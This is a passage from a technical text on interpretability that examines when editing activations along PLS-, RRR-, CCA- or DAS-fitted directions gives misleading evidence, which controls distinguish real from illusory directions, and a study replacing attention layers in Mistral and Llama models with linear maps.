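DAS searches for directions that change the output. PLS, RRR and CCA use only the activations and the targets, so they don't include a dormant part just because it would make a patch succeed. In the two-unit example, unit 2 has no covariance with the property, so PLS would return unit 1 alone, and patching along it would correctly have no effect.

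RRR and CCA are more prone to this problem because they can give weight to a unit that only cancels noise. Suppose now that unit 1 carries the property plus noise of variance 1, and unit 2 carries only the same noise, scaled by a tenth. Both methods give the weights (1, −10). An edit of length 1 along these weights moves unit 2 by about 1, which is ten times its standard deviation. If later layers respond to this extreme value, the edit may change the output through activity that almost never occurs naturally.

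A ridge penalty reduces the problem, and so does editing along the direction that encodes the property instead of along the weights used to predict it. Here that direction is unit 1, which is also the first PLS direction, although a second PLS component would add unit 2.

Even so, nothing in the fit makes the response to unit 2 match the property. The edit might raise the answer, lower it or turn it into nonsense. So if editing along a label-fitted direction moves many answers the right way, that is better evidence of use than the same result from DAS. The advantage shrinks if the researcher also uses the success of the edits to choose the layer or the strength, as happened in some of the PLS studies. But a search over a few dozen settings is much less flexible than a search over thousands of weights.

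Where the edit is made also matters. The PLS studies mostly edited hidden states in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend editing there because everything earlier layers have computed at that token passes through it. In GPT-2 Small, they found no direction in the residual stream after layer 8 that left all later components unaffected. The fitted subspace is therefore unlikely to have a completely disconnected part, though many directions may still be irrelevant to a particular task.

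An edit along a birth-year direction can also change the output by changing something correlated with birth year, such as the style of a name. The effect is then weak evidence that the model uses a representation of birth year, even though no dormant pathway is involved.

### Which controls help?

The most common control, an edit of the same size along a random direction, is also the weakest. Suppose the answer depends on five directions in a layer of 4,096 units. On average, a random edit has 5/4,096 of its squared length in the subspace they span, so a typical one has only about 3.5% of its length there. An edit along almost any direction related to the task should change the output more.

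A random direction also tends to have much less variance than a PLS direction, so an edit of the same size may be more unusual along the random one. A fairer comparison uses directions with similar variance and measures each edit in standard deviations of the scores. Fitting PLS to shuffled labels provides such directions when it still returns the layer's dominant ones. If editing along these directions changes the answers just as much, the original effect probably has little to do with the property.

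Directions fitted to other properties are a stronger control than random directions because they are also likely to affect the model's output. Comparing against them can show whether a birth-year edit affects birth years in particular or shifts any number the model gives. The PLS results showed that such comparisons can reveal large side effects even when random directions have almost no effect.

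The researcher should also keep the edits within the range of ordinary activations. Dai and colleagues mapped how a model's answers depend on two PLS components by choosing 10,000 target points between the smallest and largest values that the subspace normally takes. This avoids extreme scores, but some combinations of ordinary scores may never occur. The edit also leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged, which may make it inconsistent with the new scores. In the original two-unit example, the patched score along v equals the donor's, but the activations (0, 1) never occur, so the researcher has to check the whole activation vector.

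Two further controls are to remove the subspace, by setting its scores to their average, and to patch only its complement, which is everything outside the subspace. The table shows both controls applied to the illusory direction. For comparison, it includes a network without a bypass whose output is unit 1, so the direction (1, 0) really carries the property.

| Change to the recipient | Output: illusory direction | Output: direction in use |
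|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Patch along the direction | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the direction | 0 | 0 |
| Patch only the complement | −3 | −1 |
| Patch the whole layer | −1 | 1 |

Removing the fitted subspace does not expose the illusion. Setting the score to zero changes the recipient's activations from (−1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5), which again activates unit 2. A loss of performance after removal is therefore open to the same objection as a successful patch. If performance does not fall, the result is also hard to interpret, because the network may also represent the property elsewhere.

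Patching the complement or the whole layer does distinguish the two cases. In a linear network, the effects of patching the subspace and its complement add up to the effect of patching the whole layer. These two effects are 2 and −2 for the illusory direction, so patching the whole layer has no effect, and 2 and 0 for the direction in use, so patching the whole layer has an effect of 2. If patching the complement moves the output towards the donor's, the network uses directions outside the fitted subspace, but it may use the fitted ones too.

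These two patches are therefore the most informative controls for detecting an illusion, and fitting directions to other properties is the best control for testing specificity. Evidence about which parts of the network write to and read from a direction, such as the evidence for the residual stream in GPT-2 Small, is even more direct but takes much more work to get.

### Replacing a layer with its linear fit

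A different test is to replace part of the network with the fitted map and measure how well the network still works. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, do this to make language models faster. They run a model on 256 text samples and record the input and output of each attention layer. They then use ordinary least squares, with no limit on rank, to find the linear map that best predicts each layer's output from its input.

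They use CCA to choose which layers to replace. If ρ₁, ρ₂, … are the canonical correlations between a layer's input and output, and both have the same width, they prove that

unexplained share of the output's variance ≤ (1 − ρ₁²) + (1 − ρ₂²) + ….

They replace the layers for which this bound is lowest, without any retraining.

The bound is useful for ranking layers but gives little information about the size of the error. If all 4,096 correlations of a layer were 0.99, the bound would be about 82, but the unexplained share would be 0.02 and can never exceed 1. The bound is so much larger because it adds up the unexplained shares for all the canonical directions, while the true error is a weighted average of them. Erdogan and colleagues could also have ranked the layers by the error itself, which can be computed from the same covariances.

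The table gives average scores on eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks for two models with 32 attention layers each. Erdogan and colleagues compared their method with DROP, which deletes attention layers.

| Layers changed | Mistral 7B: replaced | Mistral 7B: deleted | Llama 3.1 8B: replaced | Llama 3.1 8B: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| 8 | 70.0 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
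| 12 | 68.3 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 67.9 |
| 16 | 58.8 | 52.9 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

With linear maps replacing 12 layers, Mistral generated text 27% faster and its score fell by about two points. In Llama, however, deleting eight layers gave the same average score as replacing eight. These tasks therefore hardly needed the layers, so a good score on them isn't evidence that the linear maps captured what the layers do.

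The maps clearly help when more layers change. In a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has 80 attention layers, replacing 54 of them with maps lowered the average from 76.0 to 65.4, while deleting 54 lowered it to 48.3. Even here, part of the difference may come from which layers were changed, because the two methods choose layers by different criteria.

The effect also varies widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. With 16 layers replaced, the smaller Llama's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell only from 81.9 to 81.6. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.1 to 39.1. A replacement may preserve performance on one task and greatly reduce it on another, so the results only support claims about the tasks tested.

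When replacing layers with a fitted linear map works and deleting them does not, the map must pass on something the tasks need. The map predicts each token's output from that token's own input, so it cannot move information between tokens as attention does. A successful replacement therefore shows that the tasks could do without this exchange in the replaced layers. It does not show that the original layers computed a linear function, or which properties they represented.

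The same approach could test a subspace found by RRR. For instance, a researcher could replace a layer with a rank-10 linear map, and compare the result with those from using a full-rank map and from deleting the layer. If the rank-10 map did as well as the full-rank map and much better than deletion, ten directions would be enough to capture the linear part of the layer's contribution to those tasks.
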